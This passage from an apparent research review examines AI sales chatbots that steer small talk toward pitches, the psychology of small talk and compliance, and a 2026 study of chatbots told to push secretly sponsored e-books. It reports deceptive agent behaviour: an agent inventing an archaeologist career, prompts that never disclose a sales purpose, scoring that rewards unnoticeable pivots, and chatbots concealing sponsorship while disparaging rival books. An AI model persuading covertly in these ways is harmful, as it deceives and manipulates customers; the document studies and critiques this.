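| Aggressiveness | 72.9 | 40.4 |

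The older version sent every simulated customer to the task system, even though the researchers had told some of them to refuse certain topics, or all of them, so 100% was never a sensible target. Chang and Chen accept that a more patient agent may miss opportunities. Whether the new rate of 59.6% is too low depends on how many of the customers were open to something SalesAgent could offer.

The older version was also barely coherent. In a published sample, the simulated customer says hello and the agent answers that it doesn't like to eat at "that restaurant". The customer then starts recommending restaurants to the agent. Some of the improvement in the ratings probably comes from SalesAgent making more sense rather than from better timing.

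A sample from the improved version shows a patient pivot. The customer is fascinated by ancient ruins. SalesAgent claims to be an archaeologist who once uncovered a temple in the South American jungle, and the two discuss Petra and Atlantis. SalesAgent then asks whether the customer has ever stayed at a hotel that felt like a step back in time. The customer describes such hotels with pleasure and asks which ones SalesAgent has stayed at, and SalesAgent hands over to the task system. The customer had not asked for a hotel, so the handover came too early under SalesAgent's own rules. The invented career raises the same problem of machine disclosure as the stay-at-home mother in the training data.

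Llama 2 played all the customers, so there were no real sales or human reactions to measure. The experiment shows that training data can make an agent pitch earlier or later, but it cannot show whether waiting increases sales or whether people like it.

### Does a gentler pivot have to be harder to notice?

The prompt for SalesBot 2.0 includes an instruction that the user and the agent "should not explicitly disclose the intent" and that the conversation should arrive at its purpose naturally. "Intent" here means the customer's latent wish, such as finding a film, not the seller's motive. The instruction also applies to the customer, who has no sales motive to hide. It delays the pitch by keeping both sides from naming the subject until late, but it doesn't address whether the agent should disclose that it is selling. None of the prompts that Chang and Chen print for building the dataset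 contains an instruction for the agent to mention that it is selling or that it is software.

The scoring is more concerning because the instructions to GPT-4 define a smooth agent as one that can steer the conversation towards a topic "without explicit transition". Under this definition, Rea would lose points for signalling its changes of subject with "so" and "anyway".

Aggressiveness is a less clear case. GPT-4's instructions describe an aggressive agent as one that is too pushy and changes the topic when the user does not intend to. An agent can lower its score by waiting for signs of interest or dropping a subject the customer dislikes, both of which are good for the customer, or by never pitching at all. A low score is therefore not in itself evidence of concealment.

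However, an agent also counts as very aggressive under the instructions if it offers the user options before the user has openly expressed an intent. If SalesAgent had asked the ruins enthusiast, "Would you like me to suggest a hotel?", it might well have scored as more aggressive than it did with the question about stepping back in time, although the customer would have had a much clearer idea of where the conversation was going. The scale that the crowdworkers used in 2022 has a similar problem, because an open change of subject can easily seem sudden. A high score for aggressiveness meant that the salesperson started recommending suddenly and made the rater uncomfortable, while the lowest meant that chat flowed comfortably into the recommendation.

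A pivot can therefore score better for being harder to notice, directly on smoothness and indirectly on aggressiveness. Customers may still notice SalesAgent's pivots, since a longer pivot gives them more turns in which to become suspicious. Chang and Chen did not measure this. A proper test would have people talk to the agent and mark the turn at which they realised a pitch was coming. Half would get an announced pivot and half an unannounced one, at the same point in the conversation.

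An agent can also move from small talk to a pitch by making an open offer. *System-Initiated Transitions from Chit-Chat to Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Liu, Ultes and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained to do this. In the main example, a user who is nervous about starting at a new school at London Kings Cross mentions that the family will visit it at the weekend. The agent offers to look for a train there if the user wants one. The user can see what the agent is proposing and can easily decline.

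Their detector can also conclude that no service is relevant, in which case the agent keeps chatting. When an offer was due, the detector picked the right kind of service about 93% of the time but got all the details right in only half of the cases. In the researchers' data, users went on to ask for the service themselves, so the researchers placed the offer just before that request. They admit that the best moment is hard to define in real conversations. They also ask whether users would feel that such offers violate their privacy. Asking for consent first might solve this, but they wonder how many people would turn the feature on.

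SalesAgent could also disclose its pivots without a new method for detecting them. Before it pivots, it already writes a line saying that it should, and a developer could use that line to trigger a disclosure of its sales purpose. This would probably lower its smoothness score.

### From training to prompting

The models in these experiments are far out of date. Chang and Chen found that Llama 2 could not play the salesperson from written instructions alone. In one sample, it announced the handover to the task system and then kept asking questions. Current models follow long instructions much more reliably, so a company can create an agent that chats before it pitches by describing it in a prompt, and change when it pitches by editing a sentence.

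*Rapport-Driven Virtual Agent* (Baihagi, García Contreras and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of prompting GPT-3.5 to build rapport through techniques such as praise, jokes and stories. One version used the techniques in a set order over 20 turns, and the other chose its own order. Twenty graduate students in Japan discussed their dream travel destinations with both. The students found the free version more natural and more satisfying, but the overall rapport scores did not differ. The two versions ran on different variants of GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the result.

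The students also talked to a version of the agent with no limit on conversation length. The number of turns was almost uncorrelated with rapport, whereas Rea's planner is based on the assumption that every extra remark brings the user a little closer. Twenty people are too few to settle whether longer conversations build rapport, and the agent was not selling anything.

Researchers have also recently studied whether the timing should depend on the customer. In *Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents* (2025), Cheng, Chang and Chen tested SalesAgent on 80 simulated customers with traits from the Myers-Briggs personality test. It succeeded in 42% of 400 conversations, and GPT-4 rated its aggressiveness at 31. Success ranged from 36% with "feeling" customers to 50% with "intuitive" ones, a difference of about seven conversations. The success rate was 42% with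 extroverts and 40% with introverts. The paper's introduction gives 82.7% for extroverts, but that is their naturalness score. A language model wrote and played these customers, so the differences may reflect its stereotypes, whereas the introverts and extroverts who met Rea were real people.

The *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (2024) tracks customers' willingness through each conversation. Willingness rose noticeably just after the start and again just before the end of conversations that led to a sale, and fell at both points in those that failed. The paper recommends that a seller who starts the conversation take particular care early on not to make the customer uncomfortable. This is sensible advice, but the pattern does not prove that a good opening causes a sale, because people who already like the product may warm to the conversation sooner.

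Agents can also learn to switch between chat and task more than once. Older datasets had at most one switch per conversation, while the conversations in *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* switch repeatedly. A sales agent trained on such conversations could drop its pitch and raise it again later, so it would not have to choose a single moment.

### Telephone sales agents that avoid small talk

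Some of the newest systems hardly chat. *AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a telemarketing agent that follows a fixed order of stages: it opens the call, discusses the customer's business, introduces a promotion, explains how to take part, deals with objections and says goodbye. At each turn, a classifier predicts the next step, and rules limit the choice to steps that can follow from the earlier ones. The agent then receives a suitable script, drawn from successful past calls, and adapts it to the customer. It times the pitch mainly by this sequence and does not look for hints in casual talk.

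Zhang and colleagues treat small talk as a distraction. One of the six skills they test is "idle-chat rejection", which means politely declining to chat and returning to the promotion. Training raised the score for this skill from 4.7 to 5.7 out of 10, but it was still the agent's weakest. When 30 sales professionals played the clients, they preferred the trained agent's replies to the untrained model's in 88.5% of comparisons. They judged persuasiveness and professionalism, and a real client might have different priorities. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark whose judge scores only progress towards a deal, also penalises irrelevant turns.

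*IB-RL* (2026) describes a telesales agent trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated customer, whose trust rises or falls depending on what the agent does.

| What the agent does | Change in the customer's trust |
|---|---|
| Gives evidence that the customer can check, or concrete details | +0.07 |
| States its identity, the source of the call and the reason for it | +0.06 |
| Makes purely transitional talk | 0 |
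| Keeps pitching at length to someone who is busy | −0.03 |
| Exaggerates guarantees or invents urgency | −0.15 |

Training with this simulated customer favours an agent that explains early why it is calling, which is close to the opposite of what GPT-4's definition of smoothness rewards. The agent gets no reward for small talk that only leads from one subject to another. But the designers chose the numbers that determine the customer's reactions, much as Cassell and Bickmore decided how invasive each of Rea's topics was. Both sets of numbers are assumptions about how people react, though Rea's were built into the agent and these are built into the simulated customer. The agent could also wait to disclose that it is a machine, since it could give a name, a company and a reason for calling while the customer still believes a human is on the line.

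## Does small talk make people trust or buy more?

Rea's designers assumed that small talk makes awkward questions easier to ask. The designers of a recent telesales agent assumed that talk used only to move from one subject to another earns no trust. In experiments, people are often more likely to do a stranger a favour or buy something cheap from them after a short chat. The effect is weaker and sometimes negative when software makes the small talk, and few researchers have measured what people buy.

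Trust and buying do not always go together. Small talk with Rea raised some people's trust without changing what they would pay. Someone can also trust an adviser completely but not need a mattress, or buy something small mainly to end a conversation politely.

Psychologists have proposed several ways that small talk could increase compliance, meaning agreement to a request. A person who hears something personal may feel they should share something in return, and the exchange may bring the two closer. People also agree more readily to requests from someone they like. A conversation may make a stranger seem like an acquaintance, or a series of questions may tire people until they stop resisting. A seller would need a different kind of talk for each. For example, an agent that relies on sharing personal information must have some to share, and tiring people would probably take more than a remark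 about the weather.

### Computers that confide first

When people respond to a confidence by sharing one of their own, psychologists call it reciprocal self-disclosure. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether consumers do this with a computer that asks them for information. People revealed intimate details more readily when the computer also offered information about itself, and when the exchange became personal gradually.

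Moon's second experiment found that an intimate exchange could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions. Schulman and Bickmore, in *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, report that people became more likely to buy a product after this kind of text conversation. This is the most direct evidence that an agent's social talk can help it sell, although "more likely to buy" could mean either that people bought the product or that they said they were willing to.

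Moon's results fit a broader finding that people apply social rules to computers. Nass and his colleagues found that people are polite when a computer asks them for an evaluation. Fogg (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and that they worked longer and did better work. But Fogg also found signs of retaliation, so applying social rules to a computer does not always make people more helpful.

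According to Schechtman, researchers in this area usually take a well-established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and check whether the result is similar. The proposed explanation is that people respond to social cues without thinking about where they come from. This method works well for showing that a computer can trigger a social response, but less well for showing whether the response is as strong as it would be to a human, or whether it lasts once people are used to talking machines.

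More recently, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli ran nine experiments and two pilot studies with 2,887 people in total, and found that consumers trusted a brand less after disclosing information to an AI than after disclosing it to a human. They explore the explanation that people imagine a larger audience for what they tell an AI and feel exploited. This finding is compatible with Moon's, which came from comparing different ways for a computer to ask. A company could use Moon's method to get customers to disclose more and still earn less trust than it would have with a human employee.

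### How a stranger becomes an acquaintance

The best evidence that chat can increase sales comes from experiments with human sellers on the streets of Poland. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski published them with Magda Nawrat and Iza Rudak in 2001, and describes them in detail in *Techniques of Social Influence* (2016).

They were following up American research by Daniel Howard, who had found that people were more likely to buy cookies for charity over the telephone if the caller first asked how they were feeling and responded to the answer. Howard thought that people who had just said they felt fine wanted to act consistently with that answer. He also expected the technique to fail if the caller stood to gain personally.

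Dolinski and his colleagues tested both ideas by having a young woman offer incense for sale to 100 women in a city centre. She made the offer immediately to half of them, and 3 of the 50 bought some. She first asked the other half how they were feeling and said she was glad or sorry to hear it. Of these 50, 11 bought incense, so the technique also worked for an openly commercial offer. Poles often answer the question gloomily, and 29 of these women did not report feeling good. Six of them bought incense, compared with 5 of the 21 who said they felt good, which does not fit Howard's explanation.

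Dolinski's explanation is that strangers usually address each other in monologue, while people who know each other hold a dialogue. Once a stranger has drawn someone into a dialogue, that person starts to respond out of habit as they would to an acquaintance, which includes agreeing to small requests.

A larger experiment tested dialogue separately from other kinds of friendliness. On a university campus, a student asked 400 people, divided into eight groups of 50, to give money for children with special needs. She varied whether she held a dialogue, whether she brought up the person's mood, and whether she referred to their being a student. Overall, 31% gave money after a dialogue and 11% after a monologue. Friendly remarks made very little difference when she didn't wait for an answer. When she said in a monologue that she hoped the person was doing well, 8% gave, the same as when she simply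 asked for money.

The Rea studies could not settle whether length explained the effect, but the times recorded in this experiment help. The longest monologue took about 21 seconds on average, and 12% of those who heard it gave money. One of the dialogues took only 16 seconds, and 36% gave, so length alone cannot explain the effect. Dolinski also describes a telephone experiment by Sébastien Meineri and Nicolas Guéguen in which callers said they hoped they were not disturbing the person. This made people more willing to take a survey only if the caller paused for a reply.

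Kelly Aune and Michael Basil offered a competing explanation, arguing that a friendly question creates closeness, which brings an obligation to help. In their experiment, 5 of 51 students gave to charity when asked directly, 13 of 51 when first asked how they felt, and 24 of 51 when the collector first established that they both attended the same university. Dolinski points out that the last two groups also had a dialogue. In the campus experiment, a reference to student life without a dialogue did not reliably increase donations.

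The content of the conversation can still matter. After a flood in Wrocław, an experimenter asked passers-by for a 15-minute interview about the local press. Before asking, the experimenter chatted briefly with some about the colour of the city's new phone booths and with others about how well the clean-up was going, and claimed either to agree or to disagree with them.

| Conversation before the request | Agreed to the interview |
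|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| Phone booths, experimenter agrees | 35.0% |
| Phone booths, experimenter disagrees | 36.6% |
| Flood clean-up, experimenter agrees | 43.3% |
| Flood clean-up, experimenter disagrees | 23.3% |

Disagreement from the experimenter made no difference on a trivial subject, but it removed almost all of the benefit of the conversation when people cared about the subject. Someone who wants a favour can therefore safely talk about the weather, but a more serious topic works only if the two people agree or one of them pretends to. A developer could easily instruct an agent to agree with every customer.

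In another test, the team asked passers-by whether men or women had the better sense of smell, and why, then offered them incense. About 1 in 5 bought some, compared with 1 in 17 of those who heard only the offer. Dolinski found that people who said their own sex had the better sense of smell were no more likely to buy than the others. But the question was related to the product, and thinking about smells for a minute might make anyone more interested in incense in a way that talking about the weather would not.

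Other researchers have found similar effects with favours. In *Complaining Decreases the Efficiency of Dialogue as a Method of Social Influence* (Białek and Domurat, 2015), students asked shoppers near Warsaw's railway stations to let them go ahead in the queue. When the student first asked for directions to the station, 91.5% of shoppers agreed, compared with 78% when the student first complained about the slow service and 48.8% when the student only made the request. These differences are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out seven people who ignored the opening remark, and because someone who asks the way to the station and then says they are in a hurry has already hinted at a good reason to be let ahead. *Dialogue and labeling. Are these helpful in finding volunteers?* reports two field experiments in which dialogue also made people more willing to volunteer at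 a day centre for children.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. A passer-by has to turn down a young woman to her face after a pleasant exchange, while a user can close the chat window. Dolinski's comparison groups heard a request from someone who had not conversed with them at all, but a shopper who asks a chatbot about coffee machines is already in a dialogue before any small talk begins. On Dolinski's account, small talk should therefore add less.

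### Liking, and questions that wear people down

In *Acts of Benevolence*, Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009) proposed that opening questions work by using up self-control. In their theory, answering demanding questions, or questions that make people want to look good, first drains a limited supply of mental energy. People short of this energy then stop thinking a request through and rely on simple rules, such as returning favours, staying consistent or agreeing with people they like.

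In the first experiment, the researchers asked 39 students to keep a food diary for two weeks. Of those who had first answered 20 questions about their eating habits, 74% agreed, compared with 40% of the others. Answering the questions also seemed to leave the students less able to argue. When told to argue against their own opinion on tuition fees, those who had answered the questions produced about three arguments on average, and the others about four.

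A later experiment asked 37 students ten questions each about taxes and varied only the difficulty. Some students got hard questions, such as how the authorities could reduce late returns without fining anyone. The rest got easy ones, such as what first came to mind when they thought of the tax office. The students who answered the hard questions did worse on a test of self-control and volunteered for an average of 2.3 future studies, compared with about one for the rest.

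Fennis and colleagues also tested the role of liking. They had 100 students trace shapes, either normally or with their non-dominant hand while watching in a mirror, which takes much more self-control. The experimenter complimented half of them on their work, then asked everyone to volunteer for future studies.

| | Compliment | No compliment |
|---|---|---|
| After the hard task | 88.5% agreed | 70.8% agreed |
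| After the easy task | 65.4% agreed | 87.5% agreed |

Fennis and colleagues concluded that tired people are more easily swayed by someone likeable. But in the same data, the compliment had no effect overall, since about 77% of the students who received it agreed, compared with about 79% of those who did not. If liking reliably led to compliance, the compliment should have helped with both tasks. Even slight contact may matter, however. Schulman and Bickmore cite an experiment in which people were more likely to do someone a favour after briefly sitting quietly in a room with them.

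Later experiments have cast serious doubt on the theory of limited self-control, known as ego depletion. In 2016, more than 20 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment on over 2,000 people and found an average effect close to zero. Vohs, who worked on the food-diary experiment, later led another multi-laboratory test that also found very little effect. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), who did much to develop the theory, accepted that it was "in need of updating", but argued that a revised version still explained the evidence better than any alternative.

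Opening questions may still have an effect despite these failures. The students may really have become more willing to keep a food diary, since someone who has just answered 20 questions about healthy eating might feel inconsistent refusing. But there is now little reason to think tiredness was the cause, and the samples were small.

Even if the theory were right, it would hardly apply to ordinary small talk. Fennis and colleagues predicted that a few simple questions would not work, because answering them takes no effort. In one of their follow-up studies, people who had only given a stranger directions worked on an impossible puzzle more than twice as long as people who had answered eight questions about their health and lifestyle. The theory would apply better to the string of questions in the mattress conversation.

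Ischen (2022), in *Persuasive agents*, found some evidence against the theory that effort lowers resistance to persuasion. In live conversations with commercial chatbots, people found talking to a voice agent more tiring than typing to a text agent. The extra effort was associated with a slightly greater awareness that the agent was trying to persuade them, which was in turn associated with slightly less interest in buying. Overall, the two agents were about equally persuasive, whereas the theory predicts that the voice agent would be more persuasive.

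### A charity bot and an exercise counsellor

For *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot called Jessie that asked people to donate to Save the Children. The 790 participants could give up to $2 of their earnings from the study. Before the appeal, Jessie asked some people personal questions, such as whether they had children, and others less personal ones, such as whether they had heard of the charity. A third group got both kinds, and a fourth got neither. Half the participants saw the name "Jessie" on the screen, and half saw "Jessie [bot]".

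People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate, and rated it as warmer, more sincere and more competent. The difference in donations was especially clear when Jessie had asked personal questions. The questions may have encouraged people who thought they were talking to a human, put off people who realised they were not, or both. People who saw no bot label but worked out that Jessie was a bot were the least likely to donate.

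Shi and colleagues suggest that this last group found it eerie to meet a machine that seemed almost human. A simpler explanation is possible, because Jessie's software misinterpreted roughly one remark in six, and an irrelevant reply could both reveal that Jessie was a bot and make its request for a donation less convincing. The researchers could also randomly assign the label but not what people believed, and trusting people may be more likely both to assume they are talking to a human and to give to charity.

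The questions were also not quite small talk, because asking whether someone has children just before describing children in danger primes them for the appeal. In the published example, the user mentions having two children, offers $1, and increases it to $2 when Jessie asks for more. An agent that had asked about the weather might have raised less money.

Bickmore, who had helped to build Rea, and Schulman tested small talk more directly in 2009. Their agent, Elizabeth, tried to persuade 47 people of the benefits of exercise. About half had only a four-turn introduction before the persuasive conversation. The rest had around 20 turns of social dialogue, in which Elizabeth asked how they were, chatted about things like the weather, and said it was only a couple of years old. Some people saw a speaking animated character, and others read text on a screen. Everyone chose their replies from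 a list.

The participants ranked ten statements about exercise by importance before and after the persuasive conversation. Without social dialogue, the statements that Elizabeth had argued for or against moved, on average, about 0.6 of a place in the direction it had argued. With social dialogue, they moved less than 0.1 of a place in that direction. The difference was statistically significant and the opposite of what Schulman and Bickmore had predicted.

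They offer two explanations. One is that the social dialogue did not measurably strengthen people's bond with Elizabeth, perhaps because 20 turns are too few. The other is that people think carefully about their own health, so they may pay more attention to the arguments than to who is making them. If the second explanation is right, small talk should help more in selling things people buy with little thought, such as a box of incense, than in selling an expensive mattress.

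People who felt a stronger bond with Elizabeth had a higher opinion of its arguments, but they did not change their minds any more than the others. A company that judges its sales agent by customer ratings could therefore easily conclude that the agent is persuasive when customers only enjoyed talking to it.

The effect of small talk on ratings also depended on the agent's form. With the animated character, people rated what Elizabeth had said slightly higher after small talk. With the text-only agent, the average rating fell from 5.5 to 4.2 out of 7. The groups had only 9 to 13 people each, so these figures are imprecise. Still, small talk did worst in the text-only form, which many shopping assistants use today.

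### Six exchanges about the flu

*Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of commercial small talk and the most discouraging for sellers. It reports four vignette experiments, each with roughly 390 to 400 people, who read a scripted scenario and said how they would react.

In the first two, participants imagined contacting an online shop about a late order. The script told them they were dealing with an AI. In one version, the AI asked how it could help and then found the order. In the other, it first talked about the flu for six exchanges. It asked what precautions the customer was taking, warned that even a small exposure could be enough, and asked whether the customer had booked a flu shot.

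The third experiment was meant to give people's answers real consequences. Participants earned ten points in a quiz that showed them advertisements, and were told that each point was worth 20 cents. They then read a conversation in which an AI helped someone find articles about gifts, and decided how many of their points to give the AI. They believed their choice could influence how the technology developed.

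| What participants read about | Measure | No small talk | Flu small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late order, first experiment | Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 5.79 | 4.91 |
| Late order, second experiment | Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 5.90 | 5.27 |
| Gift articles | Points given to the AI, 0 to 10 | 6.03 | 5.40 |

Small talk lowered the score each time. The effect on satisfaction was moderate, and people who read about the flu were still satisfied on balance. The effect on points was small, worth about 13 cents, and only just statistically significant.

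Dharmaputri and colleagues explain the results by expectancy violation, which occurs when someone behaves differently from what people expect in the situation. Customers expect a shop's AI to get on with the job. When it asks about their health instead, they are surprised, and the surprise makes the conversation feel awkward. In the second experiment, small talk raised the average score for surprise from 2.6 to 4.0 out of 7 and the score for awkwardness from 2.1 to 3.4. People felt awkward even though nobody in the scenario risked offending a human. Moon relied on the same tendency to apply social rules to computers, but here it counted against the agent.

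After the researchers controlled for surprise and awkwardness in the second experiment, however, small talk was associated with slightly higher satisfaction. This association disappeared when they also controlled for people's experience with AI and general attitude to it, so it is weak evidence that small talk would please people if it felt less strange.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to make the small talk less strange by changing its topic. Participants imagined shopping for a coffee machine. In one version, the AI began by asking whether they had had coffee yet, what kind they usually drank and whether they made it at home. In the other, it talked about the flu. Satisfaction averaged 4.92 with the coffee talk and 3.69 with the flu talk, and people found the coffee talk less surprising and less awkward.

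This shows that relevant small talk is better than irrelevant small talk. The experiment had no version in which the AI went straight to business, so it can't show whether relevant small talk is better than none. The scores are also hard to compare with the earlier ones, because this script stopped just as the AI was about to help, while the earlier scripts ended with the customer's problem solved.

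The questions about coffee are also barely small talk. A good shop assistant would want to know what a customer drinks and where, and in the script the AI says immediately afterwards that it needs to ask about the customer's coffee habits. The chat may have been more acceptable simply because its relevance made it useful. That relevance also makes it harder to notice when the selling starts, as with the question about a sore back in the mattress conversation.

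The scripts probably made small talk look worse than it had to. Someone whose parcel is late has a particular reason to want a quick answer. Six exchanges is a lot, and the AI's remarks about the flu sound more like a health warning than a friendly chat. Participants also had to accept replies the researchers had written for them, whereas a real customer could ignore the question about the flu shot and ask about the parcel. Ischen criticises vignette studies for leaving out the interaction itself, since enjoying a live conversation was one of the things that made people more receptive to a chatbot's recommendation.

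The scripts resemble a common situation, in which a customer arrives with a task and the agent delays it. But in SalesBot's conversations, the customer comes to chat and has no task to delay, so small talk would hardly be surprising and the pitch might feel awkward instead. The experiments also did not measure purchases, and in the first three the AI was not trying to sell anything.

### Which customers, and which kind of talk

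Averages can hide large differences between customers. *Making a positive (or negative) first impression with small talk* found a split between relationship-minded customers and impatient ones in both online and in-person scenarios. The relationship-minded customers liked small talk because it gave them an early feeling of rapport. Introverts and extroverts who talked with Rea differed in a similar way, although wanting a relationship with a business is not the same as being outgoing.

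A business could try to sort its customers in advance. The service research found that the choice between an in-person meeting and a video call helps identify people who want a straightforward exchange. It also suggests using marketing material to prepare customers for small talk. This fits with the flu experiments, since people told to expect small talk from an agent should be less surprised by it. Dharmaputri and colleagues propose letting customers opt in to small talk, which would have much the same effect and would spare those who don't want any. A business could take either measure without telling customers why it wants to chat with them.

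The kind of small talk also matters. Dolinski's results suggest that it should invite an answer and can be very short, since one question and a reply were enough. The flu scripts suggest that it should relate to why the customer came. Most of the successful human openings lasted well under a minute and took far fewer turns than the lead-up to a pitch in SalesBot 2.0.

Ischen followed people who talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks and found that their trust in it did not grow. This gives little support to the idea that small talk slowly makes people more willing to buy by building trust over many conversations. At each point, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more willing to buy from the brand, but higher trust at one point did not predict greater willingness to buy later. People who already like a brand may be more willing both to trust its chatbot and to buy its products.

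Apart from Moon's second experiment, none of this research links an agent's small talk to buying. The people who spent their own money on incense bought it from a human. Jessie's users donated real earnings to a charity, and Rea's users only imagined paying rent. A shop with a working sales agent could settle the question fairly easily by randomly assigning customers to an agent that makes small talk, one that spends the same number of turns on the product, or one that goes straight to the offer, and comparing sales. It should also count how many customers leave before hearing the offer and how many later return what they bought.

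## How far a chatbot can steer a purchase

Small talk is worth a seller's time only if the pitch that follows it works. A pitch can change which product someone buys, or persuade someone to buy who otherwise wouldn't. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from people who had already come to shop, so it concerns the pitch and not the small talk before it.

### Secretly sponsored e-books

Salvi and colleagues tested the first kind of influence in January and February 2026, with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it after the study. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the titles each person saw as "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of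 the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of the results. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), DeepSeek (v3.2) and Alibaba (Qwen3 235B). When a participant asked for a kind of book, the chatbot retrieved five relevant titles, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row. It followed one of four sets of instructions:

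- **Neutral placement:** The sponsored book came first, but every book kept its catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** The chatbot wrote its own descriptions and pushed the sponsored book strongly. It was never to mention the sponsorship.
- **Persuasion with disclosure:** The chatbot pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
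- **Concealed persuasion:** The chatbot kept the sponsorship secret and also had to stop participants from noticing that it was steering them. For example, it had to keep all its descriptions to a similar length.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, neutral placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
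| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share rose sharply when the researchers told the same models to sell, an instruction shoppers normally cannot see. Under ordinary persuasion, it ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. But only about 80 people used each model, and the differences between models were not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

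None of the chatbots posed as a human, and all of them recommended books as soon as participants asked. The experiment varied only when the chatbots disclosed their sales purpose, either at the start or after the participant had chosen a book. Nobody made small talk first, because the participants had come to pick a book.

### Openness cost the seller less than subtlety

The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so disclosure could have had a moderate effect or none. The researchers also recruited the disclosure and concealment groups about two weeks after the others, so comparisons with ordinary persuasion depend on the two sets of participants being alike.

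Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. Shoppers may also not know what to do with such a label. They learn that somebody paid to promote a book, but they still have one enthusiastic description and four duller ones, with no fairer account of the other four books. The models pitched in almost the same way with or without the labels, and they occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

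The chatbots that had to avoid notice persuaded far fewer people, and lost about 60% of the advantage that ordinary persuasion had over neutral placement. They also did about 15 points worse than the chatbots whose sponsored books carried labels. In this experiment, a seller would have done better to admit the sponsorship and push hard than to hide it and push gently.

The most successful chatbots hid the sponsorship but were not subtle. Participants who noticed the bias could not complain, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere next time, so a seller who cares only about the next sale would choose that approach. A real shop might value concealment more because it has more to lose when customers notice.

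### Who noticed the steering

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of all the books the system had recommended to them and marked the ones it had seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of marked books that were sponsored, so someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who said they had noticed no bias scored zero.

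The scores are low mostly because more than three-quarters of the people who used the chatbot never noticed any bias and so scored zero. Those who noticed bias under ordinary persuasion could usually tell which books the chatbot was pushing, since about 80% of the books they marked were sponsored. Among people who noticed bias on the search page, the figure was 24%, close to what guessing would produce.

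Only 40% of participants in the disclosure group reported bias, although all of them were shown a warning and labels. Some of the other 60% may have overlooked the labels. But the researchers asked only about bias, and a person can know that a book is being advertised without thinking the recommendations are biased. The 40% figure therefore probably understates how many people knew that the chatbot was promoting something.

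All the participants had agreed to take part in studies that might involve deception. If anything, this should have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers.

### A book or a dollar

Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who had been talked into a book were as attached to it as people who had chosen more freely.

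The second half of that claim is well supported, but the attachment was weak in every group. More than six in ten people preferred a dollar to a book that cost around $7, and when the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everybody took the money. The pitch moved people from one book to another but didn't clearly make them want a book more. People enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page, but they were no more confident that their book would suit them.

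The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by three points with neutral placement. It fell by one point on the search page, which was not significant. Under ordinary persuasion, about one in six of those who had kept their book now took the dollar, while a few people switched the other way.

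This resembles disclosing the sales purpose beside the purchase link in the mattress conversation, because both come after the person has chosen but before the choice is final. Most people did not change their minds. A reader who has already imagined enjoying a novel may not care who paid to promote it, and people received only a dollar for giving up the book. Someone about to spend several hundred dollars on a mattress would have a better reason to reconsider.

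The group that had known about the sponsorship from the start also fell by five points. Salvi and colleagues think people learned more from the final explanation than from the labels. The explanation also described the study as research on manipulation, and people may have given up a book because they disliked having taken part in that, whatever they thought of the book.

### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

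To study how the models pitched books, the researchers identified eleven techniques, six for promoting a book and five for disparaging one. They used three language models to search the transcripts of every persuasive conversation for these techniques, and counted a technique only when all three agreed.

Under ordinary persuasion, the chatbots nearly always described the sponsored book more enthusiastically than its catalogue entry justified, and they rarely did so for the other books. They often presented it as a perfect match for the user's tastes. They also made claims about its reception that nobody could check against the catalogue, such as that critics considered it essential. They rarely made claims that the catalogue contradicted, but did so about three percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others.

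The chatbots gave caveats about the unsponsored books or described them in a flat sentence that read like a genre label. These two techniques had the strongest association with a participant choosing the sponsored book, ahead of any form of praise. Enthusiastic language showed no such association, but the chatbots used it so consistently that there were few conversations without it for comparison. The association doesn't prove that the techniques influenced the choice, because the models chose their techniques during the conversation. A participant who already leaned towards the sponsored book might have led the chatbot to be less positive about the others.

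The concealed chatbots held back on most of this, as the differences in how they treated sponsored and unsponsored books show.

| Difference in treatment | Ordinary persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the book to the user's tastes (more often for sponsored books) | 65 points | 33 points |
| Adding caveats or warnings (more often for unsponsored books) | 55 points | 38 points |
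| Giving only a flat description (more often for unsponsored books) | 42 points | 8 points |
| Extra length of sponsored descriptions | 67 words | 29 words |

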